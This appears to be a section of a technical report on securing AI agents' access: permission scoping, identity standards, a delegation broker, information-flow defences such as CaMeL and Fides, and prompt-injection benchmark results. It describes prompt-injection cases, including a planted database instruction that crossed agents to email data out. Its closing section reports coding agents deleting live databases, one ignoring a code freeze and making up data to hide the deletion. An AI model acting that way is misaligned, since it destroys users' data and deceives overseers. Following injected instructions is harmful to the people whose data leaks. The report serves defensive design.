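| CapScope | Yes | Yes | No, approvals were off | Yes |
| AgenTRIM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A high block rate means little without the other measures. Tsai and Bagdasarian's stricter fixed rules blocked every inappropriate action, but also kept the agent from finishing any task. A server that prompted the user about every call would match PAuth's score of 634 out of 634. PAuth's result is impressive only because 100 fully specified tasks also ran without a prompt. It is less impressive for the tasks' original wording, with which 29 tasks led to a prompt.

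The block rate also depends on how often the agent attempts the attack. Under CapScope, 72 of 75 attacks failed (96%), but in 41 of the 75 runs the model never tried to carry out the injected instruction. In the 34 runs where it did try, CapScope stopped it 31 times (91%). A model that follows injected instructions more readily would test the limits harder.

CapScope more than doubled the average run time, but checking permissions probably accounts for only part of the increase. After a refusal, the agent often tried the same forbidden action again, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. A person could have ended some of those runs early, but would have been interrupted to do so.

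Finally, a test that fixes the plan in advance can't detect a poor choice of plan. MiniScope's comparison with language models works this way, so it would give a perfect score to the smallest set of permissions for sending Dana's records to the hosted service. Testing the choice would require tasks with at least two adequate plans and a record of how much access the agent's chosen plan used.

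## How far standards and common frameworks combine the mechanisms

The company that runs the report assistant needs an identity system, a token issuer, a gateway, containers for local tools and a method for choosing permissions. These parts often come from different suppliers, so they need shared formats. For example, the mail server must be able to verify the assistant's identity and interpret the limits in its token. Common standards could define these formats, but most of those written for agents are unfinished, and none covers all the parts.

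### What counts as a standard

Internet standards usually begin as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post. A draft expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. An IETF working group can adopt a draft, revise it and submit it for publication as an RFC, a numbered document whose text no longer changes. Open-source projects publish protocols under their own rules, while government agencies, industry groups and vendors publish guidance. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, whose version 1.0 came out on 20 March 2026, is voluntary industry guidance.

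| Kind of document | Who stands behind it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Published IETF standard | The IETF, after review | Token exchange (RFC 8693), mutual TLS for OAuth (RFC 8705), resource indicators (RFC 8707), Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), DPoP (RFC 9449) |
| Working-group draft | A group that has agreed to work on it, but not on the final text | OAuth 2.1, AIMS, workload identifiers, Transaction Tokens, Client ID Metadata Documents, the Identity Assertion grant |
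| Individual draft | Its authors | The Workload Authorization Grant, Transaction Tokens For Agents, the OAuth actor profile |
| Open-source protocol | The project that maintains it | MCP (revision of 28 July 2026), A2A (version 1.0, March 2026), SPIFFE |
| Government guidance | The agency | NIST's concept paper and design tenets |
| Industry guidance | The group's members | The Coalition for Secure AI's document |
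| Vendor documentation | The vendor | Okta's account of its own product, Cloudflare's Agent Access Model |

The published RFCs in this table cover general tasks, such as exchanging tokens or tying them to a key. The IETF documents written specifically for agents are all drafts. MCP's July revision is a complete release, but its authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1 and Client ID Metadata Documents, which are both still drafts.

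Developers who build on drafts have to plan for changes. In the Workload Authorization Grant, the platform's signed statement names the authorization server that should accept it. Under the current RFC, the two sides choose the exact form of that name, and a draft revision adds the server's issuer identifier as an option. Carleton recommends including both the issuer identifier and the address where the server issues tokens, so that a statement works before and after the revision.

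### The status of AIMS

By 9 September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted AIMS, the model for building agent identities from existing standards, and `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` had replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. The group now decides what goes into the text, instead of the six original authors. It hasn't necessarily agreed to everything in the draft and may not publish it. The July version was intended for informational status, so AIMS could become an RFC without becoming an Internet standard.

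According to IETF minutes from June 2026, the presenters argued that no existing framework organised all the technologies agents need, from identifiers to monitoring, and that the group should identify the missing pieces and standardise only those. Lombardo recalls that several IETF groups had each been approaching agents from their own speciality, such as workload identity or OAuth tokens.

AIMS can't be more settled than the documents it refers to. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven active working-group drafts and no RFCs. The draft closest to publication, on workload identity practices, had reached a senior IETF reviewer by July. The editors hoped to finish the drafts on credentials and proof of possession before the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco. At the July meeting, one participant pointed out inconsistencies between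 the credentials and architecture drafts. The chair replied that this was expected at this stage because the architecture follows the other documents.

AIMS also leaves some decisions to each company. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to translate its task into a list of permissions before it requests access, but the draft doesn't cover how. A company would still need something like MiniScope or Conseca for that step. The draft also omits a standard policy format, on the grounds that policies depend too much on local risks and rules. Two companies could therefore both follow AIMS and still lack a common format for stating what an agent may do.

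Other gaps came up in proposals at the July meeting, which the IETF notes summarize:

- One company's systems have no standard way to look up how to verify identities from another company's trust domain. People have to arrange this separately.
- An agent may need a user's data when the user isn't available to approve access. Participants disagreed about whether the OAuth group or the WIMSE group should solve this, and suggested at least four existing mechanisms that might help.
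- A request may contain several credentials, and services have no common way to report which one failed. One participant asked whether detailed error messages would help attackers learn about a system.

Delegation between companies is a particular weakness. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft from August, that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and only a few handovers. If Dana's assistant passes work to an outside agent, which passes part of it to an agent at a third company, those mechanisms do not adequately limit or verify the authority the last agent receives.

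### NIST's concept paper and design tenets

NIST is approaching the problem from the perspective of organisations that have to deploy agents. It took comments on its February concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task, and how an agent could convey what it intends to do. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. This last question is the problem of Alice, Bob and the shared agent, which using a separate token for each source does not solve.

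The paper listed six standards for a possible demonstration: MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on OAuth), SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as one connected graph. In August, NIST named more candidates. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens, DPoP and AuthZEN among them. AuthZEN is a standard interface through which a service can request a decision from a separate policy engine.

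The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape ten principles for agent identity systems. Staff from NIST and MITRE, a research organisation, published the principles on 27 October 2026 in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarizes the principles' combined requirements. Each agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part when the stakes are high. What an agent may do should be decided separately from what it tries to do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST also considers guardrails alone insufficient.

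Organisations have to combine the tenets and apply them according to risk. To stop a confused deputy attack, for example, NIST calls for delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. If Dana asks the assistant for the payroll file, delegation means the request to the records store is marked as made on her behalf, and least privilege blocks access to the file. The store applies a fixed policy from outside the agent, so the wording of the prompt can't change the decision.

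The tenets cover consumers as well as companies, so they are broader than the project first proposed in February. The concept paper focused on agents inside companies and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers. The consumer work may take longer because, according to @IT, NIST sees work on telling people and their agents apart as still at an early stage.

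NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to build example systems from commercially available products and publish a practice guide with the details. The concept paper's possible examples were office work, security analysis and software development. In September, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary, NIST outlined a demonstration in software development and operations. (NIST's newer documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to say AI, because of a September 2026 executive order.)

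On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its international partners issued broader guidance on adopting agents (Apostolu, *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*).

### Eight requirements for delegated access

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) gives a more exact test of how well the standards fit together. It assumes that an attacker completely controls the model's output. Even then, a well-governed agent can't exceed the authority it received, nobody can use its stolen credentials elsewhere, and its actions leave a record of who was responsible.

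They derive eight requirements from this and judge which of nine standards and token formats can meet each one. They did not include AIMS, but its July text addresses most of the same points:

| Requirement | Standards that directly provide it, according to Dantuluri and Sundi | July version of AIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every handover back to a person's approval | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the chain |
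| Only ever narrow authority at a handover | Macaroons, Biscuit | Recommends narrower tokens, but has no such rule |
| Tie credentials to their holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Supports this, but also accepts a bearer credential |
| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Recommends this |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | Describes automatic renewal |
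| Make revocation reach every enforcement point promptly | None | Makes notices optional, but requires services that receive one to act on it |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | None | Requires this |
| Decide on access outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Leaves decisions to the authorization server and the service |

No standard directly provides more than three of the eight. On these ratings, SPIFFE and Biscuit together would provide six and partly provide the other two, revocation and the audit record. But installing both isn't enough to make them work together. Somebody has to specify, for instance, how a Biscuit token names the SPIFFE identity that may use it, and what a service should do if the caller has a different identity. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that specifies how to issue, at every handover, a token that is narrower, short-lived, tied to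 the receiving agent and checked outside the model.

The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and they invite readers to question individual entries. Some are doubtful. For example, the researchers credit OAuth 2.1, macaroons and Biscuit with fully providing decisions outside the model, but also write that no standard requires such decisions and that everything depends on how a company sets up its systems. The main finding would hold even if a few entries were wrong, because no standard comes close to providing all eight mechanisms.

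The requirements also leave out capability manifests. An agent system could meet all eight even if a local file server could open every file in Dana's account, since the server might never need a token to do so. AIMS has no manifest format either, and the one in AgentBound is a research prototype. Of the four mechanisms, manifests seem the furthest from a common standard.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

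Dantuluri and Sundi also compared three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with MCP's authorization rules. They used a different method for each kind of evidence:

| System | Method | Requirements provided by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
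| MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | Read the specification | Short-lived tokens, and five others in part |

In the LangGraph test, the scripted agent requested a tool call outside its task, and the framework executed it. Using a script was reasonable because the test checked whether the framework would stop a bad call, not whether a model would make one. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the result isn't evidence of a bug, and developers have to add authorization themselves. A developer who doesn't know this may give an agent a broad token and assume the framework limits how the agent uses it.

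Another 2026 audit, by Mellafe Zuvic, supports this finding. Dantuluri and Sundi report that it covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none checked each call's arguments against a policy before executing it.

MCP got the better result, but it is a protocol that an agent built with LangGraph may use to reach its tools, so the two are not alternatives. MCP's rating also assumes that a server's developer has implemented authorization, which is optional in MCP and missing from many live servers.

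Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP partial credit for tying tokens to their holder, because each token works at only one server. But a thief who steals the assistant's token for the mail server can still use it there. They also rate MCP inconsistently. Their comparison of frameworks lists it as partly providing key replacement and revocation but no audit record, while their comparison of standards lists it as partly providing an audit record but not key replacement or revocation. MCP scores higher than the frameworks under either set of ratings, although its exact score is uncertain.

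### A broker that combines the mechanisms

To show that existing techniques can meet all eight requirements together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorization broker in about 160 lines of Python. For the report assistant, it would work as follows:

1. Dana signs in, and the broker issues a token for the access she approves.
2. The assistant proves its workload identity and receives the token, which works only for that identity.
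3. When the assistant hands work to the reviewing agent, the broker issues a new token that is short-lived, tied to the reviewing agent and limited to its part of the task.
4. Each tool call goes to the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status, and records the chain of handovers.
5. If somebody revokes a token, the broker also rejects the tokens derived from it.

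The researchers compared the broker with a system in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides what it may do. They tested four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that tries to gain extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. The broker stopped all four attacks, which had succeeded against the shared token. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or using one after it had expired, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens.

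The best-known result comes from 2,000 simulated cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. Each case had an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all of them with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

This is a much less surprising result than it looks. Let E be the set of all actions and gᵢ the set that the sub-agent was allowed in case i. The shared token allows everything, and a broker that works correctly allows only what is in the grant, so the number of actions within the attacker's reach is

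|E| = 8,100 with the shared token, and |gᵢ| with the broker.

The average of 1.5 is therefore the average size of the tasks that the researchers' simulation generated. The 5,400-fold reduction depends just as much on the size of the environment. If the researchers had added another 8,100 actions that no task needed, the factor would have doubled to 10,800 without any improvement in the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi recognise this and instead emphasise that the attacker's reach does not grow with the environment. That is an advantage of narrow grants, but it follows from the design, and the simulation mainly confirms that the code implements the design.

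The test also compares the broker with the worst possible alternative, which is giving a sub-agent access to everything. Many companies would choose something between that and access to exactly one or two actions, such as a token that can read one system. The test can't show how much the broker would improve on this intermediate access. It also starts with the correct permissions for each task, which are hard to work out for a real request.

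Dantuluri and Sundi define the confused deputy threat as an agent using authority it legitimately holds for a purpose nobody intended. The broker has no information about purposes, so it would allow an email to an attacker if the assistant's grant covered any recipient. The broker blocked the confused deputy attack in the test, so either the requested action must have been outside the agent's grant or the token must have failed another check. Nobody else can check which it was, because the paper doesn't describe the test case and the researchers have not released the code. The result shows that the broker blocks some confused deputy attacks, but not the kind the paper defines, in which the agent stays within its permissions.

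The broker also depends on secure workload identities. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity credential could use a stolen token. The broker's tokens also rely on a secret key, so they have the same drawback as macaroons when another company has to check them.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a laptop, the broker took about 2.6 microseconds to decide on a call and 5.4 to issue a token. Network delays would add to this in practice, but a model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. Running the broker and translating real tool calls into the simple pairs of tools and resources it accepts would probably be a much bigger burden for a company than the delay. The researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

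Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. They present it as a production version of the same principles, but it works differently. It uses roles and attributes to decide which tools an agent may call, and relies on a customer's existing identity provider for revocation, key replacement and tying credentials to their holder. The paper's tests cover only the small Python broker, so they are not evidence that the product meets the eight requirements.

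### What agent platforms have adopted

Employees of companies that build agent platforms are helping to write AIMS, and the OpenAI representative at the July meeting expressed strong interest in using it. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their own workload credentials instead of static keys through workload identity federation. This allows one organisation's software to prove its identity to another without the two sharing a secret.

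Federation is not yet uniform, though. The WIMSE chair observed in July that the three existing implementations differed and suggested that the group look into it. Carleton notes that each provider sets its own rules for what the credentials contain and permit. A company that uses several may therefore have to set up each provider separately.

Federation also works in only one direction so far, letting a customer's program prove its identity to a model provider or cloud service. The report assistant needs the reverse as well, because an agent hosted on a platform has to prove its identity to the mail server and records store. According to Carleton, nobody has applied federation between agent platforms and such online services.

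A proposed MCP extension would fill part of this gap, but it differs from Carleton's draft on how to keep customers apart. The extension recommends that authorization servers accept only signing keys that belong to a single customer. Carleton's draft requires a separate issuer for each customer, which is stricter. Services built for Carleton's draft could therefore reject agents from a platform that follows only the extension.

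There is little evidence about how platforms limit access in practice, and most of it concerns particular connections. Zhu and colleagues found excess access in ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors, which suggests that even large developers do not always apply least privilege when they use OAuth. Responding to a separate NIST request about agent security, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a wider mismatch between the detailed control that users and agents expect from identity systems and the still-maturing systems that organisations have put in place. For example, the report assistant could run at a company that has a modern identity system but a mail server that still offers only one scope for all sending.

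## What a correctly scoped agent can still do wrong

Suppose the company's report assistant has its own identity, its tools run under accurate manifests, every call passes through a gateway, and its credentials expire when the task ends. The strongest claim for such a system is that its limits hold even if an attacker fully controls the model. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of checks in which the model can affect how useful the agent is but "cannot manufacture authorization".

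The claim is sound if the checks run outside the model and cover every route to a tool, but it leaves a lot out. Let G be the set of actions the controls allow, and H the set of actions that would harm Dana or her company. The controls keep the agent's actions inside G. They do not ensure that

G ∩ H = ∅

A correctly scoped agent can still do harm with the access it has, either as a confused deputy or by making a mistake. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy. Other harms come from a combination of actions that are each harmless alone.

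### Four failures in the report task

The assistant needs permission to edit the draft, and the same permission lets it enter a wrong figure. For example, it might fail to find one region's third-quarter sales and use the second-quarter figure instead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of substitution in several test runs. A sub-agent that couldn't get data for the requested equipment or dates returned data for something close, and the agent above it carried on. In a banking test by Costa and colleagues, an agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without reading the transaction's description, and this broke no policy. Somebody has to compare the result with the records to catch such errors.

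An agent can also disclose a record by combining two permitted actions. Suppose the assistant is allowed to search the web and to read customer contracts so that it can explain changes in sales. It reads that a customer plans to leave, then searches for the customer's name and the word "cancellation". That search gives the information to the search company.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a system needs to catch this. A delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go. The delegation graph confirms that the assistant may search, but only the provenance graph shows that the search terms came from a contract. Some systems instead keep a history of calls and forbid certain sequences, such as a web search after reading a contract. Zhou and Zhang note that these rules work only for calls the monitor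 observes. Someone also has to anticipate each dangerous sequence.

A summary can carry restricted data onward in a similar way. The records store may limit a contract to Dana and the legal department, but that rule applies only to the contract file. If the assistant copies a sentence from the contract into the report, the board can read it. A summary can also lose the limits on an approval. "The reviewer approved sending this to the board" may become "the report is approved", and the next agent may send it to someone else. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

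Finally, an approval can lapse before the action takes effect. Say the reviewer approves the report at four o'clock and the assistant queues it for the next morning. At six the reviewer finds an error and withdraws the approval, but the mail software sends the report anyway, because the check took place at four. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites a similar case from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. A purchasing agent gets authorization for an order, the company lowers the user's spending limit, and the order goes ahead on the old token. OWASP calls this "Workflow Authorization Drift".

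### When the token permits more than the user did

Harm can also become possible before the agent does anything, when software turns a user's decision into a credential. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the user let one summary, S, go to Alice, but the token only said "send mail". They give a condition that the translation has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, the policy must permit every effect the controls allow.

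With the "send mail" token, most effects fall outside it:

| Effect the token allows | The effect in the policy's terms | Within the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server delivers S to Alice | Send S to Alice | Yes |
| The mail server delivers S to Bob | Send S to Bob | No |
| The mail server delivers the payroll to Alice | Send another document to Alice | No |

The condition depends on what the controls allow, so it fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. A tester who only watches the agent complete its task would therefore miss the problem. Controls stricter than the policy meet the condition but block some permitted work.

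Software can check the condition if the policy and the effects are both written in a suitably limited logical language, such as Datalog, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The hard part is defining α, which must account for everything a call might do. For example, if Alice's address is a mailing list, sending S to that address sends it to everyone on the list.

Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each tool operation may access, change and send, and to whom. A check against a contract misses any effect the contract omits, and may block legitimate work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce. Contracts also go out of date, for instance when a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

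The condition also does not cover whether the policy itself is right. If Dana wanted a summary without customer names but nobody put that in the policy, a perfect translation of the policy would still allow the names.

### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The main way to prevent problems like the web search and the leaking summary is information-flow control. Software labels data, and anything derived from that data inherits the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which allows or denies access to a resource but doesn't track the information afterwards.

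Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If the assistant derives z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Dana and the legal department are allowed to read the contract, and Dana and the board are allowed to read the sales records. Only Dana is allowed to read a summary that draws on both. If the mail tool requires every recipient to be allowed to read the content, the assistant can't send that summary to the board. The same rule would block the web search.

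Integrity labels create a practical difficulty. Once the model reads an email from outside, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and a rule against acting on untrusted data stops most of its work. Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this by hiding the data from the model that plans the work:

1. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
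2. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.
3. If the contents need processing, a second model that has no tools reads them and puts its answer in a new variable.
4. Before any action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels on the call and its arguments.

If Dana asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model chooses the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it couldn't add a recipient.

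Sometimes the planning model has to know what the data contains. Fides lets it ask the second model a yes-or-no question, because the answer is too short to contain an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still do harm. If the question is whether a draft has approval for release, a false "yes" could lead the agent to send confidential data out of the company. The system also has to check whether the source of the answer had the right to approve the release.

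CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any data. One model writes a Python program for the whole task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks policies at each tool call. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add new branches.

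Neither design detects a wrong sales figure or a withdrawn approval. Depending on the policy, they may also allow accidental disclosure. Under the rules that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool may send data out if all the recipients may read it or if the decision to send came from a trusted context. This stops prompt injection, but if the company's own contracts count as trusted, an assistant that includes a contract detail by mistake would pass the check. To prevent that, the company would have to check every time that all the recipients may read the data.

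### Lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, without attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Label checks alone | 0 | 42% |
| Fides without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| Fides with label checks | 0 | 50% |

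The label checks stopped the attacks, and hiding the data let the agent do some of the work the checks had prevented. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over label checks alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

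Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results for CaMeL in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrating agent, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
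| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help, so the benchmark leaves little for CaMeL to improve. They may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test with adaptive attacks in which every frontier model failed at least sometimes.

Every attack that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The report assistant could pass an instruction to the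 reviewing agent in the same way. A revised design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

This protection also prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the agent could learn only from the data that it needed another step, and it could not add that step to its fixed plan.

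These tests ran CaMeL without any policies on the data. They show that attackers could rarely change the plan, but they don't measure how well CaMeL keeps a confidential detail out of an email the plan already includes.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates alone undervalue such defences, because agents without them usually ask a person to approve consequential actions. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on Fides but tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, Dana can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The count assumes that the data is harmless and that the user approves every request. If Dana overlooked a malicious instruction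 among the ten tasks, her one endorsement would let the agent carry it out.

### The work of labelling

All of this depends on accurate labels, and most company data has none. AgentDojo had none either, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. Costa and colleagues also assumed that only an email's sender and recipients could read it, although somebody might have shared it more widely. Kravchenko and colleagues let developers add labels gradually, so an agent can still use tools that aren't labelled yet.

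Models make labelling harder because they blend text from many sources, and software can't easily tell which source a sentence in the output depends on. The cautious solution is to give the output the strictest label of anything the model has read. Over a long task, this restricts more and more data, a problem known as label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents. They measured the loss as

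L = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

where a call is sensitive if it introduces restricted data or runs after the agent has received some. In tasks with 20 calls, 4 of which introduced restricted data, sending all messages through a central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Direct links between all the agents avoided this increase, but the number of links to monitor then grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped.

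No arrangement prevented the loss entirely. The simulation used no language model and assumed that agents never forget a label, so real losses may differ. But the result supports the case for declassification, in which an authorized person or rule releases particular data. For instance, the legal department might let the board see one sentence from a contract. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because the right decision depends so much on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each action.

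### Authorization that changes with the evidence

Data labels don't help with the queued report, because the data is the same in the morning as it was at four o'clock. Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), instead recalculates what an agent may do as circumstances change:

1. The company sets a ceiling on the agent's authority.
2. The system collects evidence about the agent and its surroundings, such as test results.
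3. It uses a piece of evidence only if the evidence is still valid and applies to current conditions.
4. A policy turns the claims that this evidence supports into the agent's current authority, which can't exceed the ceiling.
5. Whenever that authority changes, a version number called the epoch goes up by one.
6. Each authorized action includes the epoch in which the system authorized it. An enforcement point rejects the action if the number is out of date.

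The third step is the most distinctive. For evidence e at time t, Shajari writes

χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. For example, a company may have tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the markets become turbulent, the test result is still genuine but no longer applies, and the system might limit the agent to making recommendations. An order from epoch 41 that is still in the queue then fails the check, because the current epoch is 42. The same reasoning applies when the company moves the report assistant to a new model, because tests of the old one may no longer justify its authority.

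The withdrawn approval doesn't change the epoch, because it affects one message and not the assistant's general authority. ACCA handles this with an optional second version number for facts behind particular actions, which the company has to configure to change when somebody withdraws an approval. An authorization can also include a hash of the action's details, so that a different recipient or a revised draft requires a new decision.

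ACCA works only if the change reaches the system. If the reviewer tells only a colleague about the error, the report still goes out. As with a revoked token, the mail service also has to check the approval again just before delivery. Even then, someone could withdraw the approval between the check and the sending, unless the service performs both as one indivisible step.

The single epoch also forces reauthorization of tasks that a change doesn't affect. If the company lowers the assistant's spending limit, the epoch rises and the queued report needs authorization again, even though the report involves no spending.

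Shajari tested a prototype with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker, and its local gateway rejected outdated orders as intended. The tests did not cover fields other than trading or the stronger guarantees that need an outside service's cooperation. Shajari also leaves to future work cases where several agents take permitted actions that are harmful in combination.

### Two deleted databases

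In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored instructions not to change any code, deleted a live database and made up data to hide the error. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

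The agent was working in development and did not need write access to the live database. A credential for the development database alone would have prevented the deletion, as long as the agent could not obtain another one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of the two databases, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying it would prevent such an error "categorically". An enforcement point that refused changes during the code freeze would also have helped, because the freeze was only an instruction to the model. A separate identity would have made the deletion easier to trace but would not have stopped it. A short-lived credential would not have stopped it either, since the deletion happened while the agent was at work.

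The second case involved PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with one call to Railway, its cloud provider. Customers lost reservations and new sign-ups. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it worked for everything in Railway's interface, including deletion. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

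This is a real example of loss between policy and token, because Crane meant to permit changes to domains but the token also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The call would have failed with a token limited to domains. A container that exposed only the files the agent needed would also have prevented the deletion, because the agent would not have found the token. A gateway for approved tools would have helped only if the company had also blocked direct connections to Railway. Information-flow control would probably have made little difference in either case, since neither deletion seems to have depended on text from an attacker.

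Agents can also affect outsiders, as Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 when it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Narrower access would have prevented both deletions, but some agents need permission to delete things. If Crane had asked the agent to remove an old test volume, a correctly scoped token might still have let it delete the wrong one. A delay gives people time to notice such a mistake. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that its dashboard delays deletions for 48 hours, during which users can cancel them. The agent had used an older programming interface without this protection. According to Plushcap's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of the same post, Railway has since extended the delay to its programming interface. A similar delay could apply to the assistant's outgoing mail.
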